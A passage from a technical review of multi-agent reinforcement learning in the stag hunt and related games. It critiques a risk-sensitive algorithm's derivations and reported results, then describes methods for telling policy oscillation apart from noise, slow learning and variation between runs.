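q = (exp(5τ) − exp(−2τ)) / (exp(5τ) − exp(−5τ)).

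This gives 0.75 at τ = 0.05 and 0.98 at τ = 0.5, compared with the 0.87 found earlier for τ = 0.2. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the point rises towards 1 as risk aversion grows and falls towards 0 as agents become more risk-seeking. They then study a population whose members revise their actions one at a time, usually picking the better action but occasionally making a mistake. As mistakes become rare, a strongly risk-averse population spends nearly all its time at joint Hare, and a strongly risk-seeking one at joint Stag.

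Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in a small gridworld with two meeting points. The better one carries a penalty of 10 if one agent strays, while the other is safer but gives a lower reward. When values were computed exactly, risk-neutral agents gathered at the safer point and optimistic agents gathered at the better one.

The formula that Ganguly and colleagues derive from their normal approximation understates how much risk aversion raises the threshold. In their formula, the increase is β√(0.7 × 0.3)/10, where β is the degree of risk aversion. Solving the condition they start from gives the same expression without the division by 10, so at β = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.75 rather than the 0.705 their formula gives.

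Their claim that risk-neutral cooperation collapses exponentially is harder to accept. The formula behind it never crosses 0.7, as noted earlier, and its gradual approach to 0.7 doesn't match how the policies would change. Suppose both hunters explore in 20% of episodes. If each would otherwise choose Stag 74% of the time, the actual rate is 69.2%, so Hare is slightly better and both choose Stag less often. That increases Hare's advantage, so the decline speeds up. If each would otherwise choose Stag more than 75% of the time, the actual rate is above 70% and both choose Stag more often. Ganguly's later *Geometry-Aware, Adaptive Risk for Agents* repeats the instability claim without a new experiment.

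### How the trust factor enters the update

RATTL stands for Robust Adaptive Trust-Region Learning. Its premise is that an agent should be cautious about noisy updates instead of noisy returns. After each episode the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner chooses Stag, giving the latest action a small fixed weight.
2. It computes p̂(1 − p̂), which is 0 for a fully predictable partner and 0.25 for one that chooses each action half the time.
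3. It computes the trust factor w = 1 / (1 + β · p̂(1 − p̂)).
4. If the agent chose Stag, it multiplies the advantage by w. If the agent chose Hare, it leaves the advantage alone.

The policy update then proceeds as usual. Ganguly and colleagues exempt Hare because its payoff doesn't depend on the partner, so there is no partner noise to filter out.

| Estimated Stag rate of partner | w at β = 1 | w at β = −1 |
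|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A positive β therefore shrinks Stag updates slightly, and a negative β enlarges them slightly. In the workshop version, Ganguly and colleagues describe w as approaching 0 when the partner is most uncertain, but at that point w is still 0.8 with β = 1 and would fall to 0.1 only with β = 36.

The factor also treats successful and failed hunts alike, unlike the optimistic update of Zhang and colleagues.

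The full algorithm adjusts β during training, raising it when the agent's latest reward is lower than the one before. It estimates the pair's total payoff by doubling the agent's reward. This works when both hunters do the same thing, but a hunter alone with the stag receives −5, so the algorithm estimates a total of −10 when the true total is −3.

The target value for β also has a problem. Ganguly and colleagues derive it by minimizing a bound with two terms, one of which they describe as falling with β. As written, that term is proportional to 1 − exp(−βε), where ε measures how much the partner varies. This expression rises with β, as does the other term, so the best nonnegative β is 0. The target would be correct if the term they describe as falling were proportional to exp(−βε). The main reported runs fix β at 1 or −1, so neither the adjustment rule nor the target affects those results.

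### What the runs showed

Ganguly and colleagues trained each learner for 3,000 episodes of a repeated stag hunt against a partner that acted randomly. RATTL reached stable cooperation with β = 1 and ended on Hare with β = −1. Plain PPO ended on a mixture with about 63% Stag, and the caption to the learning curves describes it as oscillating.

The paper summarizes the runs with two ratios. The Price of Paranoia (PoP) is the total payoff of agent and partner divided by their total if the agent always hunted hare. The Price of Anarchy (PoA) is normally a property of a game, equal to the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the results, PoA differs between learners, so the divisor there must be the total each learner achieved. A high PoP and a low PoA are good.

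| Condition | RATTL, β = 1 (PoP / PoA) | PPO (PoP / PoA) | RATTL, β = −1 (PoP / PoA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 2.88 / 1.85 | 2.51 / 2.13 | 1.27 / 4.23 |
| Noise added to rewards | 2.93 / 1.82 | 2.49 / 2.14 | 1.34 / 3.96 |
| Noise of 0.5 added to partner's strategy | 2.86 / 1.86 | 2.53 / 2.11 | 1.16 / 4.59 |
| Noise of 1.0 added to partner's strategy | 2.88 / 1.85 | 2.51 / 2.13 | 1.27 / 4.23 |

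The first and last rows are identical in all six numbers. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match that closely, so one set of results probably appears under two descriptions. The text on the partner-noise runs gives Stag rates of over 92% for RATTL with β = 1, about 75% for PPO and about 10% for RATTL with β = −1.

Ganguly and colleagues give no ranges or standard deviations in their tables. They also do not state how many runs they trained, or PPO's clipping limit, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs or entropy weight. Earlier calculations showed that several of these settings can determine whether a PPO policy oscillates. The words "volatile" and "oscillates" describe how the curves look, without a count of reversals.

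### A partner that flips a coin

At every step, the partner samples from a standard normal distribution and projects the sample onto the set of valid probabilities to get a new mixed strategy. With two actions, nearly half of these draws make the partner certain to choose one particular action. But the draws favor neither action, each draw is independent of the last, and the agent must act before it learns the outcome, so to the agent the partner is equivalent to one that plays Stag with probability one half at every step.

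The partner doesn't learn, so the experiment cannot show what happens when two agents adapt to each other. The partner's average behavior also doesn't drift, so if PPO's policy kept oscillating, the cause must be PPO's own updates or sampling noise, as it would be for an agent training alone.

The added partner noise makes little difference across the rows of the table. Noise that favors neither action leaves the partner's average Stag rate at one half, which would explain this. The runs also don't test the situation the theory describes, in which cooperation exists and has to survive disturbances, because this partner's average Stag rate never exceeds 0.7.

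### Which payoffs the learners received

With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, Stag earns 0 on average against a coin-flipping partner and Hare earns 2, so risk-neutral PPO should learn Hare. A policy that plays Stag 63% of the time would earn 0.74 per episode. Either PPO failed badly at a simple task, or the training runs used other payoffs. Ganguly and colleagues list 5, 2 and −5 with their theoretical predictions but don't state the payoffs used in training.

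PoP is the learner's total payoff divided by the total when the agent always hunts hare, and PoA is the best possible total divided by the learner's total. The learner's total cancels when the two are multiplied, so their product doesn't depend on the learner. It is about 5.3 in every row of the results. Each ratio can therefore be calculated from the other, so RATTL's lead on both counts as one result.

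With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the best total is 10. If the agent always hunts hare and the partner flips a coin, the agent receives 2 and the partner −1.5 on average, so the product would be 20. If both always hunt hare, the product would be 2.5. Neither value is close to 5.3.

Payoffs of 4 for joint Stag, 1 for Hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone do fit the published numbers. The best total is then 8, and an agent that always hunts hare leaves the pair with 1.5, a ratio of 5.33. PoP becomes 1 + 2p, where p is the agent's Stag rate. The reported values of 2.88, 2.51 and 1.16 then correspond to Stag rates of 94%, 75% and 8%, close to the rates reported for the partner-noise runs. These payoffs are inferred, but they account for both the ratios and the rates.

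If it is right, the experiment was much easier than the theory suggests. The indifference point is 0.25 and the partner cooperates half the time, so Stag is the better action, earning 2 on average against 1 for Hare. PPO, at 75%, had not fully learned this, and RATTL with β = 1 had come closer. The gap between them would then reflect how well each algorithm learned an easy task within 3,000 episodes, and would not involve cooperation under threat.

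### What scaling the Stag advantage can change

The trust factor might still explain why the two RATTL versions went opposite ways. To test this, let G be the average payoff of Stag minus the payoff of Hare, and p the agent's probability of choosing Stag. If the baseline that PPO subtracts from payoffs is up to date, it equals the policy's current average payoff. The average advantage is then (1 − p)G for Stag and −pG for Hare. The slope of the objective is the first minus the second, which for plain PPO is G. RATTL multiplies the Stag advantage by w, so the slope becomes

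w(1 − p)G + pG = G · [w(1 − p) + p].

The bracket is positive for any positive w, so the slope has the same sign as G. RATTL therefore moves the policy in the same direction as PPO on average, and the indifference point stays at 0.7. Only the step size changes, by at most 20% smaller at β = 1 and at most a third larger at β = −1.

The published algorithm computes w after updating p̂ with the partner's current action, which changes this result slightly. When p̂ is near 0.7, a successful hunt therefore gets slightly more weight than a failed one. If the latest action has a weight of 0.1, the indifference point moves from 0.7 to about 0.695 at β = 1.

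An outdated baseline has more effect. If b is the baseline, the slope is zero when w times Stag's average payoff above b equals Hare's payoff above b. With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, this happens at

q = 0.7 − β · p̂(1 − p̂) · (b − 2) / 10.

Suppose an agent's baseline is still 4 from a period of successful hunts, and its partner's Stag rate has fallen to around 0.7. With β = 1, the threshold drops to about 0.66, which helps the agent stay with Stag. If a run of bad hunts has instead left the baseline at 0, the threshold rises to about 0.74, which makes Stag harder to recover. Both situations can arise because RATTL's written algorithm uses the mean of past rewards as its baseline. The trust factor can help the agent keep playing Stag, but only while the baseline is too high.

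Ganguly and colleagues offer a theorem as proof that RATTL makes cooperation easier to sustain. In the theorem, the threshold falls by β · 0.7 × 0.3 / 10. The formula above gives the same reduction when the baseline is exactly 3, one unit above Hare's payoff, but nothing in the algorithm keeps the baseline at that value.

The thresholds they print for three games do not all follow from the theorem:

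| Game (payoffs: both cooperate, safe action, cooperate alone) | Risk-neutral threshold | Printed threshold at β = 1 | Threshold from their formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (5, 2, −5) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.679 |
| "Chicken" (4, 2, −1) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.552 |
| Pure coordination (3, 1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.259 |

Only the figures for the last game agree. In the stag hunt, a threshold of 0.58 would require a baseline of about 6.9, but an average of past rewards cannot exceed the largest reward, which is 5. The printed gain of 17% for this game is the percentage fall in the threshold, although the accompanying note defines the gain as growth in the range of partner behavior that supports Stag. By that definition, a threshold of 0.679 gives a gain of 7%. The second game is also not Chicken under the paper's payoff rule, because the best reply to a cooperating partner is to cooperate.

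Against the coin-flipping partner, with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the average update points towards Hare for PPO and both versions of RATTL, for any baseline within the range of possible payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 1 and 0, it points towards Stag for all three. The published rule therefore does not send β = 1 to Stag and β = −1 to Hare on average under either set of payoffs.

The difference between them could be due to chance, since an agent that has a few failed hunts early may almost stop choosing Stag and so learn little more about it. Chance is a weaker explanation if the noisy conditions were separate runs, because the same ordering appears there. Alternatively, the code may differ from the published rule, for instance in how it combines the trust factor with PPO's critic or normalization.

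### A label that changes sign

In the main experiment, Ganguly and colleagues call β = 1 "risk-seeking" and β = −1 "risk-averse". A second figure, which compares five settings over 200 episodes, reverses these labels, with β = 1 and β = 2 labeled risk-averse and β = −1 risk-seeking. The second usage agrees with their theory, in which a positive β means risk aversion and a negative β leads to optimism.

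The outcomes switch along with the labels. In the main experiment, β = 1 leads to Stag and β = −1 to Hare. In the second figure, when the partner is noisy 40% of the time, cooperation falls to about 50% with β = 1 and β = 2 but stays above 90% with β = −1. The label "risk-seeking" goes with cooperation in both cases, but the same value of β has opposite effects.

The conflict would disappear if the second figure applied β to returns and the main experiment applied it to the trust factor. The caption suggests this, since Ganguly and colleagues present the figure as support for their result about return-level aversion. The figure does fit that result. If the partner picks at random 40% of the time and otherwise always chooses Stag, it cooperates in 80% of episodes, which is above the risk-neutral threshold of 0.7 and below the 0.87 that entropic aversion of 0.2 would require. But under this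 reading, the figure would not be evidence about whether the trust factor works.

The same figure also counts against their account of risk-neutral learning, because the risk-neutral setting stays above 90% cooperation at 40% noise, although their theory predicts collapse once noise pushes the partner below the threshold. They list among their contributions that risk-neutral learners and prosocial learners, which also value their partner's reward, collapse where RATTL does not. However, plain PPO is the only baseline they name for their experiments.

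### A rerun that would test the claims

The remaining result is that, of three programs trained against a partner that picked its action at random with equal odds, RATTL at β = 1 chose Stag most often. Mohammadi and colleagues prove separately that return-level risk aversion makes Stag harder to sustain, so that claim doesn't depend on these runs.

A rerun could start with a test that takes little compute, training PPO and both versions of RATTL against the same coin-flipping partner, once with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 and once with 4, 1 and 0. All three should learn Hare in the first game and Stag in the second. If the results for β = 1 and β = −1 still differ over many runs, the code must differ from the published update.

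The second step is to test whether cooperation lasts under the payoffs the theory uses. Both hunters should have their own networks and start at a Stag probability of 0.85, because PPO hunters with random starting policies rarely reached joint Stag in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, and runs that never reach cooperation can't show whether it lasts. With exploration in 20% of episodes, the partner's actual Stag rate starts at 0.78. With exploration in 40%, it starts at 0.71, very close to the threshold.

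Each learner should face three kinds of partner. The first keeps its policy fixed but still explores. The second replays the policies that a learning hunter went through in a different run, so it changes without responding to the learner. The third learns. If PPO keeps reversing against the fixed partner, co-adaptation is not needed to explain the reversals. If reversals appear only with the replayed and learning partners, a changing partner is enough to cause them. If they appear only with the learning partner, that would suggest they come from the two agents' responses to each other, as Ganguly and colleagues propose.

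The rerun also needs a control that multiplies both advantages by w, since this shrinks the steps without treating Stag differently. If the control retains cooperation as well as RATTL does, smaller steps explain the benefit. The critic should be tested too, because an outdated baseline is the main way the trust factor can move the threshold. When Tang and colleagues transfer a policy to a game with new payoffs, they first train the critic alone with the policy fixed, and report that this makes learning much more stable. Running RATTL with and without this warm-up would show how much of its effect comes from the baseline.

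## How to tell oscillation from slow learning, noise and variation between runs

Ganguly and colleagues judged from the shape of PPO's learning curves that it was oscillating. Checking such a judgment requires a few extra training runs and records that most papers don't publish.

### Why a reward curve is not enough

Suppose a player in the effort game earns about 0.6 per episode throughout training. It may be the worker in a settled pair where the other player shirks. It may share a policy with its partner that stays at the indifference point, where both work 60% of the time. Or the shared policy may keep swinging between working 54% and 66% of the time. Each player then averages 0.596, which is too close to 0.6 to tell apart on an ordinary plot.

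In the stag hunt, a hunter whose partner chooses Stag 70% of the time earns 2 on average whatever it does. Its policy could move from always Hare to always Stag and back without changing its average reward.

Plotting the cooperation rate helps only if each run has its own line. If player 1 works 60% of the time on average over ten runs, all ten may be steady at 60%, all ten may be swinging out of step with each other, or player 1 may always work in six runs and never in the other four. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) notes that training results often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level. The mean then falls between the clusters, where there are few runs.

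### Counting reversals

The basic data are each agent's action probabilities, recorded after every update in every run. In a game with many states, an experimenter can record them for a fixed set of states. Counts of the actions taken are a poor substitute because they include sampling noise. If an agent's probability of working stays at 60%, its observed work rate over 50 episodes still has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

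*Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures changes in action probabilities within single episodes in two ways. "Jerk" is the largest change in an action's probability between neighboring steps, and the oscillation count is the number of times the probability crosses the decision boundary. Both measures work equally well across training updates, but the oscillation count depends on the choice of boundary. A policy that swings between 0.54 and 0.66 never crosses 0.5, even if it crosses its indifference point on every swing.

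Counting reversals avoids choosing a boundary. A reversal is a change in the opposite direction from the previous change. The overshooting policy worked out earlier went through 0.620, 0.544, 0.653, 0.583, 0.700 and 0.640. It reversed at all four opportunities, and the average size of its changes was 0.086.

The share of opportunities at which a policy reverses is a clue to the cause:

- An overshooting policy reverses at nearly every update.
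- A steady policy appears to reverse about two thirds of the time if the experimenter estimates it from separate small samples of actions.
- A policy that moves by independent random steps reverses half the time.
- A pair that circles in matching pennies once every 32 updates reverses at one update in 16.
- A slow learner with accurate gradients doesn't reverse.

Noise produces many tiny reversals, so the count should include only reversals after which the policy moves by at least a stated amount, such as 0.05. A single large reversal isn't oscillation, since when two stag hunters start on opposite sides of 0.7, a policy can reverse once on its way to an equilibrium.

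### Spread within a run and between runs

Chan and colleagues measure variation within a run separately from variation between runs. Within a run, they take the differences between successive evaluations, which removes most of any slow improvement, and compute the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of those differences in a sliding window. Between runs, they smooth each curve, then take the interquartile range across runs.

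They apply these measures to performance, but the measures also work for action probabilities. If ten runs all swing between 0.54 and 0.66 at every update, the differences alternate between +0.12 and −0.12. The spread within each run is then 0.24, and the spread between runs is close to 0. If five runs settle at 0 and five at 1, the spread within each run is 0 and the spread between runs is 1.

Taking differences hides slow cycles. A policy that circles between 0.4 and 0.6 once every 32 updates has a within-run spread of only about 0.03. Drawdown, another of Chan and colleagues' measures, is the drop from the highest value so far, and it reaches 0.2 for this policy however many updates the fall takes.

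The interval between evaluations can also hide a cycle or make it look slower than it is. If a policy alternates between two values from one update to the next, evaluating it every tenth update always gives the same value. If a policy with a 32-update cycle is evaluated every 31 updates, it appears to go through a slow cycle lasting 992 updates.

### Distance to a best response

A player's best-response gap is the highest payoff it could get against its partner's current policy, minus the payoff it gets now. Suppose hunter A chooses Stag with probability 0.5 and hunter B with probability 0.75. A earns 2.25 and could earn 2.5 by always choosing Stag, so its gap is 0.25. B earns 0.5 and could earn 2 by always choosing Hare, so its gap is 1.5.

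The gap shrinks towards zero in a pair that is learning slowly, and it is zero in a settled pair, even at a poor equilibrium such as joint Hare. In a pair that circles, one player's gap can briefly fall to zero, but the two gaps are never close to zero together. If two players in matching pennies circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.4, their gaps always add up to between 0.8 and 1.13. Overshoot is harder to detect this way, because a player's choice barely changes its payoff near an indifference point. In the effort game, a swing between 0.54 and 0.66 gives gaps of only 0.03 to 0.04.

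In zero-sum games, half the sum of the two gaps is called exploitability. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote code that computes it exactly for five games with millions of distinguishable situations, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. Over 7,000 training runs, PPO and two similar methods matched or beat four algorithms designed to avoid the cycling that researchers expected from PPO in self-play. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier PPO baselines may have done badly because of poor tuning, including too small an entropy bonus. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures exploitability to compare its method, VRPO, with IPPO and MAPPO, and reports that VRPO's was more than 15% lower than every baseline's.

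Rudolph and colleagues compare exploitability at the end of training. If a policy cycles, its exploitability depends on when training stopped, so testing for oscillation requires measuring it at many checkpoints. If the game is too large for an exact calculation, the experimenter can freeze one agent and train a new one against it. The new agent's return is a lower bound on the best possible payoff, so low measured exploitability may only mean that the new agent learned badly.

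### Average policy against final policy

In matching pennies, the average of a player's past policies can settle while the latest policy keeps cycling. To play the average, the player picks one past policy at random at the start of each game and uses it until the end.

Comparing the final policy with the average policy can expose a cycle. Suppose a matching pennies player circles the equilibrium at a distance of 0.4, and training stops when it is showing heads 90% of the time. An opponent who wins on a mismatch can earn 0.8 per game against this final policy by always showing tails. No opponent can expect to earn anything against the average over a full circle, which shows heads half the time. If training is just slow, opponents can exploit both policies.

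The comparison can mislead in cooperation games. If two hunters both choose Stag for half of training and both choose Hare for the other half, each one's average policy is 50% Stag. If they draw their past policies independently, they earn 1 each on average, less than when both choose Stag or both choose Hare. Both must draw from the same moment in training to reproduce what the pair did.

### Pairing checkpoints

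A checkpoint matrix pairs every saved version of one agent with every saved version of its partner. The table below shows one for matching pennies, using four checkpoints from one 32-update circle at a distance of 0.4 from equilibrium. Each entry is the matcher's average payoff.

| Matcher from update | Opponent from update 4 | Update 12 | Update 20 | Update 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.32 | −0.32 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
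| 12 | +0.32 | +0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 20 | +0.32 | +0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 28 | −0.32 | −0.32 | +0.32 | +0.32 |

A training curve plots only the diagonal of the table, where each agent meets its partner from the same point in training. The other cells show the cycle. Every matcher beats half of the opponents and loses to the other half, and later matchers do no better than earlier ones. If the matcher were improving steadily, the payoffs would rise down each column.

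Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, built such matrices for PPO in a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors. They saved 100 checkpoints per training method and played 30 games for each cell. When PPO trained against its latest copy, each checkpoint beat the ones just before it and lost to the ones just after it, but switched between winning and losing against more distant checkpoints. This can happen because, in cyclic games, beating the latest opponent doesn't imply beating earlier ones, as *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains.

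When Hernandez and colleagues drew opponents evenly from the whole training history, most checkpoints beat most earlier ones. When they drew opponents only from the later half of that history, the agent beat policies in that half and lost to those just outside it. Each result comes from one training run, which they describe as representative.

### Freezing the partner

Besides measuring the swings, an experimenter can intervene to help identify their cause. The most useful intervention is to stop one agent's learning in the middle of a swing and let the other agent continue to learn. The agent that is still learning should keep its critic and its optimizer's accumulated state, since resetting them could also change its behavior.

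If the swings continue, learning by the partner can't be sustaining them, which leaves PPO's own updates or sampling noise. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) documents swings of this kind in language models that learned to use tools with no learning partner. The randomness of their policies repeatedly rose and fell during training.

If the swings stop when the partner is frozen, the agents' reactions to each other were necessary, but the payoffs alone may not explain the swings. In the effort game, the shared policy overshoots 0.6 because its partner changes whenever it does. With a partner frozen at 0.62, the agent moves to always shirking and stays there, so the swings stop even though oversized steps caused them.

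The frozen partner's probability of choosing Stag should not be too close to the indifference point. If the partner chooses Stag 70.5% of the time, the learner needs about 8,300 Stag episodes before the gap between its actions' expected returns equals one standard error, so its policy may wander because of noise alone.

Researchers also freeze partners to make training work or to isolate a mechanism. Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz froze the rest of the van fleet during each episode while one van learned. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains a new agent against a frozen one that had learned to adapt to its opponent within an episode, and the new agent learns to extort it. When two such extortionists train together, they first learn to cooperate, but in some runs they later collapse to mutual defection, which a test that ends too early would miss.

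### Smaller steps, larger batches and no entropy bonus

Reducing the step size distinguishes cycles caused by the payoffs from oscillation caused by overshoot. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two players who each choose one of two resources and incur a larger penalty if they choose the same one. This is a potential game, so small steps lead to an equilibrium. With a very large step size, players who start with identical policies end up switching together between two policies. Working through the update rule shows that each player's probability of choosing a given resource alternates between about 86% and 14%. With a step size one tenth as large, the same players settle at 50%. If the resources have different penalties, large steps can produce chaotic behavior.

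The run with smaller steps must be longer. In matching pennies, cutting the step size to a tenth increases the number of updates per circle from about 32 to 314, so a run of the original length could show only part of one circle, which looks like slow learning.

Increasing the batch size distinguishes noise from overshoot. Sixteen times as many episodes reduce the standard error of the estimated payoff gap to a quarter of its previous value, but an update that always reaches the clip limit still overshoots by the same amount.

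Removing the entropy bonus tests whether the bonus is keeping a policy between the two actions. For example, the hunter that the bonus kept at 73% Stag against a fixed partner would move to always choosing Stag. If swings appear only after the bonus is removed, the bonus was damping them.

A plot of entropy cannot replace this test. An agent that always chooses Stag for 100 rounds and then always Hare for 100 has the same action frequencies over those 200 rounds as one that flips a coin, so its measured entropy is also 0.69. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots one agent's entropy over 200-round windows while it and a partner both learn. The plot is consistent with continued adaptation but, as the paper notes, it doesn't test whether the policies have stopped changing.

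### Replaying the partner's policies

An experimenter who has saved the partner's policy after every update can train several new learners with those policies in their original order. The partner then changes as it did before but no longer responds to the learners. If the learners reverse direction at the same updates, the partner's changes are causing the reversals. If they reverse at unrelated times, noise in their own training is the more likely cause. If they settle, the original swings depended on the two agents responding to each other.

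The learners should generate their own episodes with the saved policies rather than learn from the original recordings. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that learn from another agent's data, and attributes much of their difficulty to having too little data on actions the other agent did not prefer. In the stag hunt, recordings of a hunter who rarely chose Stag would contain little information about Stag.

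The table sets out what each cause should produce under these tests.

| Cause | Pattern within a run | Partner frozen | Smaller steps, longer run | Larger batches | No entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle in the payoffs | Regular reversals, many updates apart | Swings stop | Swings persist | Swings persist | Swings persist or grow |
| Overshoot against a co-adapting partner | Reversal at nearly every update | Swings stop | Swings fade | Swings persist | Swings persist or grow |
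| Sampling noise | Irregular reversals | Swings continue if the partner is near the indifference point | Swings shrink | Swings shrink | Wandering may widen |
| PPO's own instability | Irregular swings or a collapse | Continues | May improve | May improve | Hard to predict |
| Mixture held by the entropy bonus | No lasting reversals | Stays mixed | Stays mixed | Stays mixed | Usually moves |
| Slow learning | Steady trend | Trend continues, unless the partner's learning was driving it | Same path, more updates | Clearer trend | Trend usually continues |
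| Different equilibria | Each run settles, but runs differ | Stays settled | Runs still differ | Runs still differ | Runs still differ |

Several causes can act together. For example, when two players learn matching pennies with large steps, the payoffs make their policies cycle and the step size makes the cycles spiral outward.

### Measuring coordination directly

Researchers have also begun to measure how agents work together, not only how much reward they get. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a test in which agents choose among tasks spread over a map. If several agents pick the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers counted these conflicts and lost turns.

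One study compared pairs of algorithms across nine versions of the test, with five training runs per algorithm. In 121 of 276 comparisons, average returns were within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121, one algorithm had at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and in 38, one lost at least twice as many turns as the other. Adding a penalty for conflicts to the training reward cut the conflict rate by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8% for three algorithms, while their return on the original task changed by less than 0.4%.

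A single process measure can also mislead. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots blocked each other less than IPPO's, with 0.16% of movements canceled against 2.27%. But this was largely because they were doing so little. They made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while IPPO's made 2.7.

These counts come from finished policies, so they don't measure oscillation during training, but an experimenter could repeat them at each checkpoint. The policies would then have to sample actions from their probabilities. Cardei and colleagues evaluated them deterministically, which for a PPO policy normally means always taking the most probable action. Under that rule, a player whose probability of working swings between 54% and 66% would appear to always work, and one whose probability moves from 49% to 51% would appear to switch completely.

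*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method for finding situations in which trained agents fail together. The paper defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by an agent that would also act badly alone. DisQ compares the highest return that each agent predicts at the start of an episode. Agents with a shared reward should roughly agree, so DisQ runs only the episodes where their predictions are far apart.

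In a task where one agent tells another where to go, DisQ combined with a genetic search found failures in 18.2% of its episodes, compared with 5.0% for random testing. DisQ didn't help in every task, and in one with three agents, applying it to random tests selected episodes with fewer failures than usual. Gross and colleagues count any episode with an unusually low reward as a failure, so their numbers don't measure how many failures came from incompatible choices.

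DisQ needs agents that predict a return for each action. PPO policies output only probabilities, and MAPPO's agents usually share one critic, so there are no separate predictions to compare. IPPO agents with separate critics do predict returns for states, but comparing those would work only if the agents shared a reward. In the effort game, a settled worker expects 0.6 and its partner expects 1, so a large difference between their predictions would not indicate a problem.

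## How to design a comparison with a modified algorithm

Freezing a partner or making the policy updates smaller can show why a PPO run oscillates. To show that a modification to PPO reduces the oscillation, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same. In published comparisons, the two algorithms often also differ in tuning, computing power or training partners, and any of these can produce a difference in results.

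### Check that the new code can still be PPO

Most modifications have a parameter that turns them off. With that parameter set to zero, the new program should exactly reproduce PPO's training curves if both programs start from the same random seed, the number that fixes all later random draws. If the new code draws extra random numbers, the curves will diverge even when the algorithms are equivalent. Giving the added parts their own random number generator avoids this.

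The check takes more care for the two risk-sensitive algorithms discussed earlier. Ganguly and colleagues note that RATTL becomes an ordinary policy gradient method when β = 0, but their full algorithm also adjusts β during training, so the rate of adjustment has to be zero too. Even then, the written algorithm isn't PPO, because it has no clipping and no critic. The check therefore has to use the PPO version that produced the results.

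SRPO divides by its risk aversion τ, so τ can't be zero. A very small τ makes the adversary imitate the partner, but the adversary is still a separate network that lags behind the partner. A cleaner check is to replace the adversary with the partner's current policy and compare the result with IPPO.

Small differences in code can matter more than the idea under test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, traced most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO to details outside the core algorithm. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained two predators and two prey on a grid, using either independent Q-learning or a central version that learns values for a team's joint actions. On an 8×8 grid, the better method depended on the code's default for breaking ties between actions with equal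 values. The agents had passed a test against random opponents, but they had reached only about half of the 11.3 million possible states, most of those once or twice.

### Give PPO the same search

PPO baselines can improve a lot with tuning. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained IPPO with different entropy weights on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. They tested the agents with their training partners and in cross-play.

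| Players | Entropy weight | Score with training partners | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, plain IPPO with the higher weight outscored every specialized cross-play method Forkel and colleagues compared it with, the best of which had scored 24.30. An experimenter who tested a new algorithm against IPPO at 0.01 could have claimed a nine-point gain that changing this one setting provides. The scores with training partners barely differ between the two weights, so an experimenter who tuned on those scores alone would have preferred the worse setting.

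The theory behind the result is that a large enough entropy weight leaves only one joint policy for exact gradient learners to reach, wherever they start. That policy treats interchangeable actions alike, so separate runs don't adopt conflicting conventions. But the required weight can be too high for agents to learn effectively. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between training and cross-play closed only at such weights. In the cooking game of Qu and colleagues, changing the entropy weight alone did not make cross-play reliable. Experimenters can't predict which case applies, so they have to search a wide range of weights. Forkel and colleagues report that earlier work on Overcooked used weights between 0.005 and 0.1, while some of their own cross-play scores were still rising at 0.5.

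The search should also include structural choices, such as whether agents share a network. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* tested PPO in a game where two drones chase targets and two observers help find them. Agents with separate networks averaged a reward of 125, while agents that shared a network with the other agent of their type averaged −4. A new method that looks impressive against PPO with shared networks may not look impressive against PPO with separate ones.

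With equal budgets, each algorithm gets the same number of settings and runs per setting, and the same ranges for shared parameters. In *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) tuned every algorithm separately on every task. The modified algorithm usually has at least one extra parameter, which its trials also have to cover.

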